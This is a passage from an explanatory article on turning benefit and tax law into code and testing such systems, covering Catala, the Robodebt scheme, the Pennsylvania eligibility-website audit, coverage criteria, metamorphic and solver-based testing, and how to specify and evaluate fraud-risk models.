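- If two or more exceptions give answers, the program stops with an error, because nothing tells it which should win.

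An exception can have exceptions of its own. That seems to fit the invented benefit well, and a programmer who followed the order of the policy might write:

- General case: the household qualifies if its income is below 1,500, and otherwise does not.
  - Exception: if it has a disabled member, it qualifies.
    - Exception to the exception: if that member lives in state-funded residential care, it does not qualify.

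Four households show what goes wrong.

| Monthly income | Disabled daughter | Result of this version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | None | Refused | Refused |
| 2,200 | At home | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 2,200 | In care | Refused | Refused |
| 1,400 | In care | Refused | Qualifies |

In the last household, the innermost exception applies, so the program uses that exception's result without checking the income. This can be fixed by deciding separately whether the household has a claim through disability. By default a household has no such claim, but it has one if it includes a disabled member, unless that member lives in state-funded care. The household then qualifies if its income is below 1,500 or it has a claim through disability.

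Default logic gives a lawyer and a programmer a shared way to write exceptions, but they still have to decide what each "unless" applies to. The faulty version gives the right result for three of the four households, and a hurried team might test only those three and miss the error.

The rule about conflicts helps in a different way, by revealing when two rules clash. A household on 1,400 with a disabled daughter at home qualifies on both grounds. If the programmer enters the two grounds as rival exceptions, the program stops, even though both lead to the same answer. This is inconvenient, but an agency can send stopped cases to a caseworker and fix the code. An ordinary program may apply whichever rule comes first, without anyone learning that the two clashed.

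### What Catala's designers encoded and proved

Merigoux and colleagues encoded about 15 per cent of Section 121, including its core and its most used exceptions, in four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. They also encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, the payments to households with children. That calculation is based on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoded version is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

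The researchers compared their program with the official online simulator on a set of test cases and found no disagreement. They then read the simulator's source code, which belongs to the open-source project OpenFisca, and found a mistake. Under article L755-12, the income cap on these benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but the code applied it. The project corrected the code after the researchers reported the mistake.

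Their test cases had missed the error, presumably because none described a well-off, one-child family overseas. The researchers found it because they had to deal with every article to encode the law. The mistake could have discouraged a claim, but it would not have cut anyone's payment, because the simulator only tells families what to expect and a separate system pays them.

The proof covers one of several stages in Catala's compiler, the program that turns code people write into code a machine can run. The paper's description of Catala programs as "correct by construction" might suggest a broader proof. The stage it covers replaces default logic with the ordinary operations of other programming languages. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that if a default-logic program produces a value, its translation produces the matching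 value. The proof took about 3,500 lines and one person-month.

The proof does not cover the earlier stages or every feature of the language. The compiler also runs a separate, unproven version of the code, roughly 100 lines long, which the researchers compared with the proven version by eye. No proof about a compiler can show that the code means what the statute means, so the household on 1,400 would still be wrongly refused even if the compiler were correct.

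### Rebuilding a benefit system from the law alone

For its next project, the team chose French housing benefit, which the national family benefits fund already calculated with a computer system called Cristal. The benefit paid about 18 billion euros a year to more than 5.5 million recipients, according to slides by Merigoux (2022). Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few earlier projects had tried to replicate a program in production. The researchers had no access to Cristal's code, so they worked from the published law and interviewed the officials who write it.

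*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) describes a 7,000-line program based on 106 pages of law. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours working together, and legal research and other programming took another 120. That is little time for a benefit of that size, although the result was a research prototype and not a system fit to pay people.

The researchers found errors in the law itself. An executive order gave one amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 and left out a table of figures that the calculation needs. The government corrected both errors in an order of July 2022. A program that followed the published text exactly would have used the wrong amount, so whoever encodes a law has to check whether its numbers are plausible. In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, Merigoux and two co-authors treat such mistakes as an ordinary part of how ministries write rules.

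They also describe three kinds of choice that developers make without noticing, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. In the invented benefit, for example, a programmer might store "in residential care" as a single yes or no for the whole household, without thinking of this as a legal decision. This simplification works until a household has two disabled members, one in care and one at home, and the program refuses the household.

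An agency may prefer to leave very rare situations out of a program. Sending these cases to staff is often sensible, but the program has to recognise them so that it doesn't treat them as common ones. The Catala project's handbook advises against leaving them out, on the ground that a public service should cover every situation in the law, but this seems too strict.

In 2026 Catala is still mainly a research tool. The documentation for version 1.1.0, on OCaml's *package catala*, describes the compiler as unstable and its certification as partial, and lists no agency that uses the language to pay or charge people. The French tax authority did adopt Mlang, a different tool from some of the same researchers. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* explains that Mlang modernises the infrastructure that processes the authority's existing tax code. Mlang makes the tax calculation easier to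 run and inspect, but it doesn't establish whether each line of the code matches the law.

### Programmers who read the same law differently

Computers apply rules consistently, but experiments in which several people encode the same law suggest that the rules themselves can differ depending on who encodes the law.

Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on turning a law into code, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over a commute of about an hour and gave the readings and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Each programmer worked alone on software to count the violations and issue mock tickets. One group had to enforce the letter of the law, another had to enforce its intent, and a third worked from a specification that had been through legal review.

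For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. On average, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued hundreds of tickets, and those written to follow its intent issued only a few. The reviewed specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

A speed limit may be the easiest kind of law to encode, because it only requires comparing two numbers. Writing the program still means answering questions that a police officer settles without thinking. If a driver stays slightly over the limit for ten minutes, is that one offence or, with a reading every second, 600? Does dipping below the limit for a moment start a new offence? How much sensor error should the program allow for? The programmers had no legal training, so lawyers might agree with each other more than they did.

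*Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021), by Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment in which legally trained people encoded provisions of an Australian statute. Their versions became much more alike when they agreed on the key terms beforehand. They still interpreted the provisions differently, partly because the provisions were complicated and partly because some participants encoded them in finer detail than others. This supports settling definitions before anyone writes code, and it also suggests that a single lawyer's reading is only one of several possible readings.

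In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik, Banovic and colleagues watched 15 teams turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Even in the mixed teams, most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh, and the participants did not notice.

That result casts doubt on the advice to have lawyers and programmers encode law together. Catala's method may work better because both people work on the statute's own text and the lawyers know the field. But the Catala projects are demonstrations with no comparison group, so they don't show how much the method itself reduced errors. An agency with a high-stakes system should therefore have two teams encode the law separately, then find out whether each disagreement comes from a team's mistake or an ambiguity in the law.

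### Language models as drafters

A large language model can also draft the rules. This is a more modest role than deciding cases, because people can inspect and correct the program before it affects anyone, and the program then always gives the same answer for the same facts.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises tests that a team from Georgetown University's Beeck Center and its partners ran between June 2024 and February 2025. The team used seven American states' policies on SNAP, which helps poor households buy food, and Medicaid, which pays for their health care.

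In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o, then a leading model, to fill in a template of eligibility rules for a given state and programme. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary less between states. Giving it the official documents fixed much of the problem. The researchers used a template because, when they first asked the model to find the rules by itself, its answers changed with the wording of the request.

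Another experiment asked for working code and compared three ways of asking.

| Method | Output | Coverage of the rules | Did the code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request with a policy excerpt | Incorrect | Partial | Yes, but unstable |
| Detailed instructions that addressed earlier faults | Partly correct | Improved | Yes, more reliably |
| A chain from summary to outline to code | Incorrect | Partial | No |

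The chain did badly because errors at each step carried over into the next. Even the best method needed a human expert to check the result.

These scores come from 2024 models and shouldn't be used to judge what a model can draft in 2026, but one finding may still hold. When GPT-4o summarised policies from the official documents, its summaries were generally accurate but often incomplete. A missing exception is harder to catch than a wrong one, because the reviewer sees only the rules that are in the draft. For example, if a draft of the invented benefit states the income limit correctly but leaves out the disability route, every line is true, yet applying it would refuse every disabled person's household above the limit. The reviewer should therefore go through the marked-up statute first, checking that each condition and exception is in the draft, and then read the draft for mistakes.

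### Robodebt: a correct program for an unlawful rule

Most of the errors so far were slips by the people who drafted a law or turned it into code. In Australia, however, the government chose a rule that contradicted the law and used software to apply it on a huge scale.

Australian law based working-age benefits on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015 a government scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt compared the income people had reported with annual earnings in tax records. If the two did not match and the person couldn't supply payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

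Suppose a woman earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. Her tax record shows 26,000 for the year. Dividing this by 26 gives 1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 for which she truthfully reported zero.

To see the debt appear, say that the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 for every 100 of earnings above 200. On earnings of 1,000, the payment would be

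600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200.

She received 600, so the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by 400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for 5,200, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging does no harm to somebody who earns the same every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their earnings have changed. Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. If someone on benefit all year earns 400 one fortnight and nothing the next, the average is 200, and the software would miss a small but real overpayment. A system built to find debts sends no letter in such a case, so people hear about its mistakes only when they lose by them.

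Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.73 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million from about 381,000 of them. Under a settlement he approved that year, it paid 112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million, subject to court approval, after claimants challenged the first settlement using evidence that emerged later.

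Much of that evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose this advice. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft.

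Even perfect verification of the software against its specification would not have revealed the mistake. The specified steps were to take the annual income, divide by 26, recalculate the benefit and subtract. A second program written independently from the same steps would have agreed with the first to the cent. In the woman's case, both programs and a tester using a calculator and the specification would have produced 5,200, because the test oracle contained the same mistake as the program.

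A single test case drawn from the statute would have exposed the error, because someone working only from the Act and the woman's payslips would have calculated a debt of zero. Averaging can be appropriate elsewhere. For the cleaner who is paid every four weeks, dividing a year's pay by 12 may well be the better reading of "monthly income". Whether averaging is lawful depends on the law being applied, so only someone who reads that law can check it.

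The lawyers had seen that the instruction to average clashed with a provision about fortnightly income, but they had no power to stop the launch. Writing the code beside the text would have let any reader see the clash too. In an agency that takes the lawyer's review seriously, the software cannot go live until a named lawyer has signed the specification, and an official who overrules her must do so in writing. The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. An outside expert could have found this fault from the line that divided by 26, without seeing the source code.

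## Testing a rule-based system

A tester runs a rule-based system on cases with known correct answers and checks its outputs against them. One run per case is enough, because the same input always gives the same output. Choosing the cases is harder, because even a small benefit could involve more different households than anyone could test. The methods below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, where a stronger method rules out more faults if every test passes.

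### Cases written by experts

A lawyer or an experienced caseworker invents a household, works out the result from the law by hand and checks whether the software gives the same result. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes public administrations in which whole departments do this work. It is slow, and every change in the law means repeating some of it.

A few test cases can still reveal a lot. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Nina Olson, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, tried several tax-filing programs for the 2005 tax year on four fictitious scenarios. In some scenarios, the taxpayer qualified for Hurricane Katrina relief. Several programs included no questions about this relief, so a real taxpayer in that position would have missed out on it.

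A passed case proves only that the software gives the right result for that household. Experts also tend to choose typical households as test cases. For the invented benefit, they might choose a poor household, a better-off one, and a better-off one with a disabled daughter at home. A program that left out the residential care exception would pass all three tests.

### Boundary values and decision tables

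Many mistakes occur at the point where the result should change, so testers try a value just below the limit, one at the limit and one just above it. The value just below should differ from the limit by the smallest unit the software accepts. For example, if households qualify with an income below 1,500, a program that rounds income to a whole number before comparing it would treat 1,499 correctly but would round 1,499.99 to 1,500 and wrongly refuse the household.

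A decision table combines such values with the other facts that matter and gives the right result for each combination. For the invented benefit, three incomes and three types of household make nine tests:

| Monthly income | No disabled member | Disabled member at home | Disabled member in state-funded care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,499.99 | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 1,500.00 | Refused | Qualifies | Refused |
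| 1,500.01 | Refused | Qualifies | Refused |

A program with "at or below 1,500" instead of "below 1,500" would wrongly pay the two refused households in the middle row. A program in which residential care cancels every claim, as in the faulty draft with nested exceptions, would give the wrong result in the top right corner.

Nine correct results show that the program handles these household types properly around the limit. To conclude anything about an income of 900, the tester must assume the program does nothing special there. That assumption would be false if a programmer had left in last year's legal limit of 1,000.

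The table also covers only the household types it lists. It has no column for a daughter in privately funded care, whose household should qualify at any income, or for a household with one disabled member at home and another in care. Adding both makes fifteen tests, which are still easy to run, but each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of combinations, and ten such facts give 1,024.

### Branch coverage and the four-test example

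Testers can also measure how much of the program their tests run. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every decision in the code both ways. For the invented benefit, one test that ends in payment and one that ends in refusal are enough, which is a very low standard.

Aviation uses a stricter coverage criterion, modified condition/decision coverage. It mainly requires tests to show that each condition independently affects the result. For each condition, the tester finds two cases that differ only in that condition and have different results. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that DO-178B, the aviation standard of the time, required this coverage for software whose failure could be catastrophic. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) gives the same requirement for the later standard, DO-178C.

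Here A stands for an income below 1,500, B for a disabled member, and C for that member living in state-funded residential care. The correct rule is A or (B and not C). A programmer might misplace the brackets and write (A or B) and not C.

| Test | A | B | C | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | False | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 2 | False | False | False | Refused | Refused |
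| 3 | False | True | False | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 4 | False | True | True | Refused | Refused |
| Not run | True | True | True | Qualifies | Refused |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Each pair has different results, so the four tests meet the aviation criterion. The wrong rule passes all four and fails only when all three conditions are true. (C cannot be true without B, because somebody has to be the disabled member in care.)

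The four tests also meet the criterion on the incorrect program. A coverage report would therefore show 100%, and every test would pass, even though the software would refuse every poor household with a disabled member in care.

The reason is an effect called masking. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) defines a condition as masked if changing it, with the other inputs fixed, does not change the decision. Under the correct rule, a low income masks residential care because a poor household qualifies whether or not a member is in care, but under the wrong rule, residential care still changes the decision. The two rules give different results only for a poor household with a member in care, and the criterion can be met without testing that case.

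A tester could replace test 1 with the household that was not run. The new set of four also meets the criterion, because that household and test 4 differ only in A, and it catches the misplaced brackets. But it no longer contains a poor household without a disabled member, so it would pass a program that used B and (A or not C), which refuses every such household.

Only testing every combination of conditions rules out every wrong rule. Badhera, Purohit and Taruna (2012), in *Fault Based Techniques for Testing Boolean Expressions*, give the number of combinations as 2ⁿ for n conditions. The invented benefit has eight combinations, of which six can occur, so the agency should test all six. Badhera and colleagues also mention flight software with 30 or more conditions in one expression, which means over a billion combinations. For 30 conditions, the aviation criterion can be met with as few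 as 31 tests if each condition appears only once.

People in aviation have disputed whether even that is worth the cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75 per cent of respondents called the requirement difficult and 74 per cent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, in which the extra tests found important errors and cost little more than weaker forms of coverage. A benefit agency has an easier choice because it can test every combination in its short rules and use the aviation criterion only for the long ones.

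No form of coverage detects missing code. If the programmer forgot the residential care exception, the program has no branch for it, and the tests can cover all the code without including anyone in residential care.

### A second program: the Pennsylvania audit

A second program, written from the law independently of the system being tested, can supply right answers for as many cases as a computer can run, so nobody has to work out each one by hand. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, used this method on "Do I Qualify?", a public website in Pennsylvania where households enter their details and see whether they are likely to get various benefits. The site does not make official decisions, but a wrong "no" can stop a family from applying and leaves no record the family could challenge.

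The researchers had asked for the source code and been turned down, so they tested the site from outside. The audit had four steps:

1. Generate realistic test households.
2. Enter them on the website automatically and record the results.
3. Translate the eligibility rules into code that gives the right answer for each household.
4. Compare the two sets of results and look for patterns in the disagreements.

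The households came from the Pennsylvania part of a 2017 US Census Bureau survey. The survey lacked answers to four of the website's questions, so the researchers estimated them. They trained models on other national surveys to estimate savings and other resources, medical expenses, and operations that prevent pregnancy. They randomly marked 0.45 per cent of young adults as having grown up in foster care, the rate they had calculated from state figures.

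A script then submitted 68,983 households through the website's forms, using at most ten connections at a time to avoid slowing the site down for real users.

The test oracle was a set of Python functions, one for each benefit. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science wrote them from statutes and policy manuals that ran to hundreds of pages. Where the website did not ask for a fact that the law required, the researchers sometimes wrote a strict and a generous version of the function, so that the true figure would lie between their results.

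| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to the second program | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 (strict) or 4,641 (generous) | Refused every household |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Approved 939 households that did not qualify; missed foster children |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 21,071 | 21,568 (strict) or 26,945 (generous) | Counted schoolchildren's earnings as household income |
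| Cash assistance | 2,266 | – | Refused grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 | – | Sent people over 65 to the insurance marketplace instead of Medicare |

A dash means that Escher and Banovic gave no total for their own program.

The child care result is the most serious. At least 4.6 per cent of the test households were potentially eligible, and the website refused all of them. Including families with an unemployed parent who might have a job lined up raises the share to 6.7 per cent. To check that their script was not at fault, the researchers entered ten of the eligible families by hand, and the website refused those too.

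With school meals, by contrast, most errors were wrongful approvals. Of the 939 households that the website wrongly approved, 334 had six-figure incomes. One family of five had an income of 828,500 dollars, against a limit of 55,815. The website correctly identified 99.4 per cent of the families that qualified, but it refused sixteen because it had no question about foster children, who qualify whatever the family's income.

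For food assistance, every household the website approved also qualified under the strict version of the second program, so the website wrongly refused at least 497 households. In one family of four, the parents earned 39,000 dollars and their sixteen-year-old son earned 5,000. The income limit was 41,200 dollars, and the rules exclude the earnings of a schoolchild who lives with a parent. The website refused the family but approved it when a researcher changed the son's earnings to zero.

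A disagreement between two programs shows only that at least one is wrong. Here the oracle was one researcher's reading of the law, so the follow-up checks matter. The child care and food assistance errors are convincing because the researchers reproduced them by hand and identified the provision that the website had broken. The cash assistance findings rest on an outdated manual. It still described a programme that the state had ended in August 2019, a month before the audit, so the researchers left that programme out.

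The counts don't measure how many people were harmed, because nobody knows which families used the website or gave up after seeing the result. Two programs can also agree and both be wrong if their programmers misread a provision in the same way.

Escher and Banovic chose realistic households over extreme ones because they wanted to know which people the errors would affect. But few realistic households have incomes exactly at a limit, so even a large sample of them can miss a boundary error that the nine tests in the decision table would catch. An agency that can run its own software should use both the realistic sample and the decision-table tests.

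Any expert-written case about a poor working couple with a toddler would have revealed the child care error, so finding it did not require 68,983 households. This suggests that nobody at the agency had run such a case on the live website.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test doesn't require knowing the right answer to any single case. The tester changes one fact and checks that the output changes in the right direction, or stays the same if the fact should make no difference. Escher and Banovic used this method to test an intrusive question on the website, which asked women who wanted cash assistance whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. The researchers could find no legal reason for the question. They resubmitted 9,074 households with the answer changed from yes to no, and no result changed.

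Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues built a tool around this idea for American tax software, where working out the correct tax for even one person takes expensive expertise. With legal and tax experts, they turned official guidance into 16 relations that should hold between similar taxpayers. One is that a blind person must not end up worse off than a sighted person whose return is otherwise identical. The tool randomly generated pairs of taxpayers and ran them through the 2018 to 2021 versions of OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program.

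They found no failures in the 2018 and 2019 versions, but several in the later ones. One relation concerned the earned income tax credit, which goes to workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, married couples filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not get the credit, so claiming it should not have changed their refund. The tool compared couples who claimed the credit with otherwise identical couples who did not, and the claim changed the result in all 18,258 tests of the 2020 version.

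Married people who filed separately could not get the credit in 2020, and the software failed 16,381 of the 19,936 tests of such filers. Nobody had corrected the code, but the 2021 version passed every test because Congress had changed the law and the faulty behaviour happened to match the new rule.

Errors that increase a refund can still hurt the taxpayer. In a 2013 case, the US Tax Court held that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against a penalty for an inaccurate return.

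For the invented benefit, a useful relation is that a household must never lose its benefit because it gains a disabled member, wherever that person lives. The rule with misplaced brackets breaks this relation, because a household on 1,400 with no disabled member qualifies but the same household stops qualifying once it has a disabled daughter in care.

But a metamorphic test can show only that results are consistent with one another, not that they are correct. A program with a limit of 1,400 instead of 1,500 would satisfy the relation for every household. So would a program that refused everybody, because no household would have a benefit to lose.

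Somebody also has to write the relations correctly. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses language models to derive them from legal documents, including some relations that compare more than two taxpayers. This saves tedious work, but a relation that misstates the law can raise false alarms or hide a real error, so a lawyer should check each one before anyone relies on it.

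### Solvers that search every case

The strongest methods use a solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist. Goutagny and colleagues developed CUTECat, a tool for programs written in Catala, which combines a solver with ordinary test runs. This technique is called concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic".

The tool runs the program on one case and records each condition that determined the route through the code. It then reverses the last condition, asks the solver for a case that fits, and runs the program again. It continues until no untried route is left. Suppose the invented benefit's program checks income first, then disability, then care:

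1. A household with no income and no disabled member qualifies, because its income is below 1,500.
2. The tool reverses that condition, and the solver supplies a household on 1,500 with no disabled member. The program refuses it.
3. The tool reverses "no disabled member". A household on 1,500 with a disabled member at home qualifies.
4. The tool reverses "at home". The program refuses a household on 1,500 with a disabled member in care.

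CUTECat reports any case that crashes the program, falls under two conflicting rules or isn't covered by any rule. For example, if a Catala programmer had entered low income and disability as conflicting exceptions, the tool would find a household that meets both conditions before a real one applied.

The researchers tried CUTECat on the Catala version of French housing benefit for tenants. In 6 hours and 37 minutes, the tool generated 186,390 tests and found one conflict, which affects people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand. The authorities had considered the situation unlikely and had not said which rule should apply.

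Since mature programs contain few such faults, the researchers also made 20 faulty versions of the program by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found the fault in all 20, in about half a second on average. This is a good result for conflicts and gaps, but every planted fault produced one of these. A wrong income limit produces neither, so the tool would not report it.

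To find a wrong limit, someone has to compare the generated results with the law. CUTECat helps by preferring round amounts, which are easier to work with by hand. But round amounts move the tests away from the boundaries, where a household on 1,500.01 would reveal more than one on 1,600. There are also far too many tests to read, since 186,390 tests at one minute each would take a lawyer about 390 eight-hour days.

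A tester can also use a solver to check a specific property of a program. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the usual technique, which is to state the opposite of what should be true and have the solver look for an example. A tester might search for a household with an income below 1,500 that the program refuses. The solver would return one with a member in care if the rule had the misplaced brackets, and would prove that no such household exists if the rule were correct.

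The tester can also ask for a household on which two independent programs disagree. If none exists, the programs agree on every possible input, which no number of individual tests could prove. This is the check to aim for when a rule is high-stakes and short enough to encode twice.

Solvers handle some kinds of rule better than others. CUTECat only partly supports lists and dates, and for operations such as adding a month to a date it uses ordinary test runs instead, so it may miss some routes. Benefit rules use lists and dates heavily because they depend on who is in the household and when something changed.

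### Faults that these tests cannot find

Tests cannot detect that a rule is unlawful if their expected answers come from the same rule. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, would have passed even a solver's check against its own specification.

Comparing a system's results with those of a second program also fails to detect false input data, because both programs work from the same wrong record. Test households contain no such errors, since their details are true by definition. Incorrect travel records led HM Revenue and Customs to suspend child benefit. Finding errors like these requires checking the data against people's actual circumstances.

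Some circumstances are also missing from the rule or the form. For example, a disabled son might spend half the year in a state-funded hospital, and the invented rule does not specify whether a hospital counts as residential care. A solver can try every income and both answers to the question about care, but it cannot add a question about hospitals.

The Pennsylvania audit had a blind spot like this. For food assistance, a household is a group of people who live together and buy and prepare meals together, so two families in one flat may be able to apply separately. The website had no question about this and was built on the assumption that everyone in a home bought and prepared meals together. Escher and Banovic's program used the same assumption, so comparing the two could not reveal the problem. A benefits adviser who had helped such families would probably have noticed the missing question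 at once, so agencies should ask advisers and claimants for real situations and check whether the form can record them.

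## Specifying and testing a model that learns from past cases

Nobody can write a rule that identifies which households' recorded incomes are wrong, but an agency can review some households thoroughly and fit a model to the results. The model then estimates how likely each remaining household is to be overpaid, and staff review those with the highest estimates.

### What replaces the written rule

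No statute describes what a false record looks like, so the agency has to choose what goes into the model's specification. For the invented benefit, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target (what the model predicts) | The household received at least 50 too much in the past three months |
| Labels (the right answers for past cases) | The result of a full review |
| Permitted inputs | Facts on file on the day of scoring, without nationality |
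| Cost of each error | 600 for a missed overpayment, 150 for an unnecessary review |
| Threshold | Review the household if its score is above 20% |
| Limit on group differences | No group's rate of unnecessary reviews is more than 1.25 times another's |
| Pass mark | At least 25% of reviews find an overpayment |

A small change to the target can change whom a model flags. Fraud requires an intention to deceive and overpayment does not, so a fraud model trained on overpayments will flag confused people as suspects. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that Britain's Targeted Case Reviews, which check Universal Credit claims, can find underpayments too. A model trained only to predict overpayments won't select the underpaid claimants who would gain from a review.

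The inputs must be facts the agency already has when it scores a case. If past files include the number of letters an investigator sent, a model will predict overpayments from it very well, because investigators send more letters once they find something. For a new case that number is zero, so the model loses the accuracy it appeared to have on past cases.

The costs determine the threshold. If p is the probability that a household is overpaid, a review is worthwhile when

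p × 600 > (1 − p) × 150,

which holds when p is above 20 per cent. If the agency stops the household's money during the review, an unnecessary review might cost 600 instead of 150, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. An agency may prefer to skip this step and review as many households as it has staff for. But that also sets a price. Reviewing everyone above 5 per cent amounts to accepting 19 unnecessary reviews for each overpayment found.

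The agency should set the pass mark before anyone sees a test result. A model can be measured in many ways, so a team that has spent a year working on it can usually find a measure that makes it look good.

### Labels record whom officials investigated

Records of past cases rarely show what was actually true. A label such as "found to be fraud" means an official chose to investigate the person and then concluded there was fraud. People whom nobody investigated have no label, and a developer who marks them all as honest builds the officials' choices about whom to investigate into the model.

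Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 10,000 recipients, of whom 500 are overpaid. Officials review 4,000 people in the north and 1,000 in the south, picking at random within each district. They find 200 overpayments in the north and 50 in the south. If the developer treats everyone else as correctly paid, the overpayment rates in the data are 2 per cent in the north and 0.5 per cent in the south, and the model learns that northerners are four times as risky. If the agency then divides its next 5,000 reviews in proportion to risk, 4,000 go to the north again. The new labels repeat the old pattern, so each year's data seem to confirm the model.

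Leaving out the people whom nobody reviewed solves the problem here, since both districts then show 5 per cent, but only because officials chose whom to review at random. If southern officials had reviewed only people named in tip-offs, they might have found 300 overpayments in 1,000 reviews, and the model would have learned that southerners are higher risk. An agency needs some fully reviewed cases, selected at random, both to fit the model and to test it.

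Reviewers can also get a case wrong, or apply a stricter standard to some people. British MPs have warned about models that learn human biases from historical data, as The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports. More data of the same kind won't remove these biases, and a test that uses the same labels won't detect them.

### From stored cases to a live trial

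The first test uses held-out cases, which the developers set aside before fitting the model. If the agency reviewed a household twice, both reviews must be held out or both used for fitting. Otherwise, the model may predict the result of one review correctly because it was fitted to the other.

A stricter test uses cases from a later period than the training data. Developers might fit the model to cases from 2023 and 2024, then test it on cases from 2025. This is closer to real use, where the model scores cases that arrive after it was trained. For example, an empty box on the old claim form may have been a good sign of an overpayment, but the 2025 form doesn't accept empty boxes. The model would then be less accurate on 2025 cases, and a random split would hide this by mixing both forms in the training and test data.

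The results depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of recipients who are overpaid. Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 recipients are overpaid, and a model flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of those paid correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Rightly paid | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 13,500 | 86,500 | 100,000 |

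Only 4,000 of the 13,500 flags, or about 30 per cent, are correct. The model catches most wrong payments, but seven in ten of the people it flags are getting the right amount. This is because rightly paid people outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. If the base rate were 1 per cent, about 7 per cent of the same model's flags would be correct.

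Overall accuracy is useless here, because the model is right about 89.5 per cent of recipients and a program that flagged nobody would be right about 95 per cent. Comparing the model with random selection is fairer. Reviewing 13,500 randomly chosen recipients would find only 675 wrong payments. A recipient flagged by the model is about six times as likely as a randomly chosen one to have a wrong payment, although most of the flags are still wrong.

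The next property to test is calibration, which means that the scores match real frequencies. If 1,000 households have scores of about 30 per cent, thorough reviews should find about 300 overpayments among them. If reviews find 150, the scores are twice as high as they should be. The model may still rank households in the right order, but a threshold based on costs will send reviewers to many households that aren't worth reviewing.

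Testers then calculate the error rates for each group, with a confidence interval for each rate. Suppose the model flags 10 of 50 people in a small group who were paid correctly. The error rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 33 per cent, so the true rate could be close to everyone else's or three times as high. Finding no significant difference in a group that small is weak evidence of fairness, and testers need a larger sample.

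A model also has to beat whatever the agency does now. If experienced staff would find 3,400 wrong payments in 13,500 reviews of their own choosing, the model's 4,000 is a gain of only 600. The fair comparison is a live trial in which the agency randomly splits new cases in half, lets staff select from one half and the model from the other, and gives both the same number of reviews. Reviewers shouldn't know who or what selected a case. They should also review a random sample of unflagged cases, because otherwise nobody will find the 1,000 people the model missed.

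### Why two reasonable kinds of fairness conflict

A group limit needs a measure, and two sensible measures usually can't both be met. The first is calibration within each group, which means that a given score should indicate the same likelihood of overpayment in every group. The second requires that correctly paid people face the same risk of being wrongly flagged in every group, and that overpaid people have the same chance of being missed.

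Take a model with only two scores, 32 per cent and 2 per cent, which flags everyone with the higher score. It is perfectly calibrated in both of these groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overpaid | 500 (5%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 320 | 960 |
| Flagged but correctly paid | 680 | 2,040 |
| Overpaid but not flagged | 180 | 140 |
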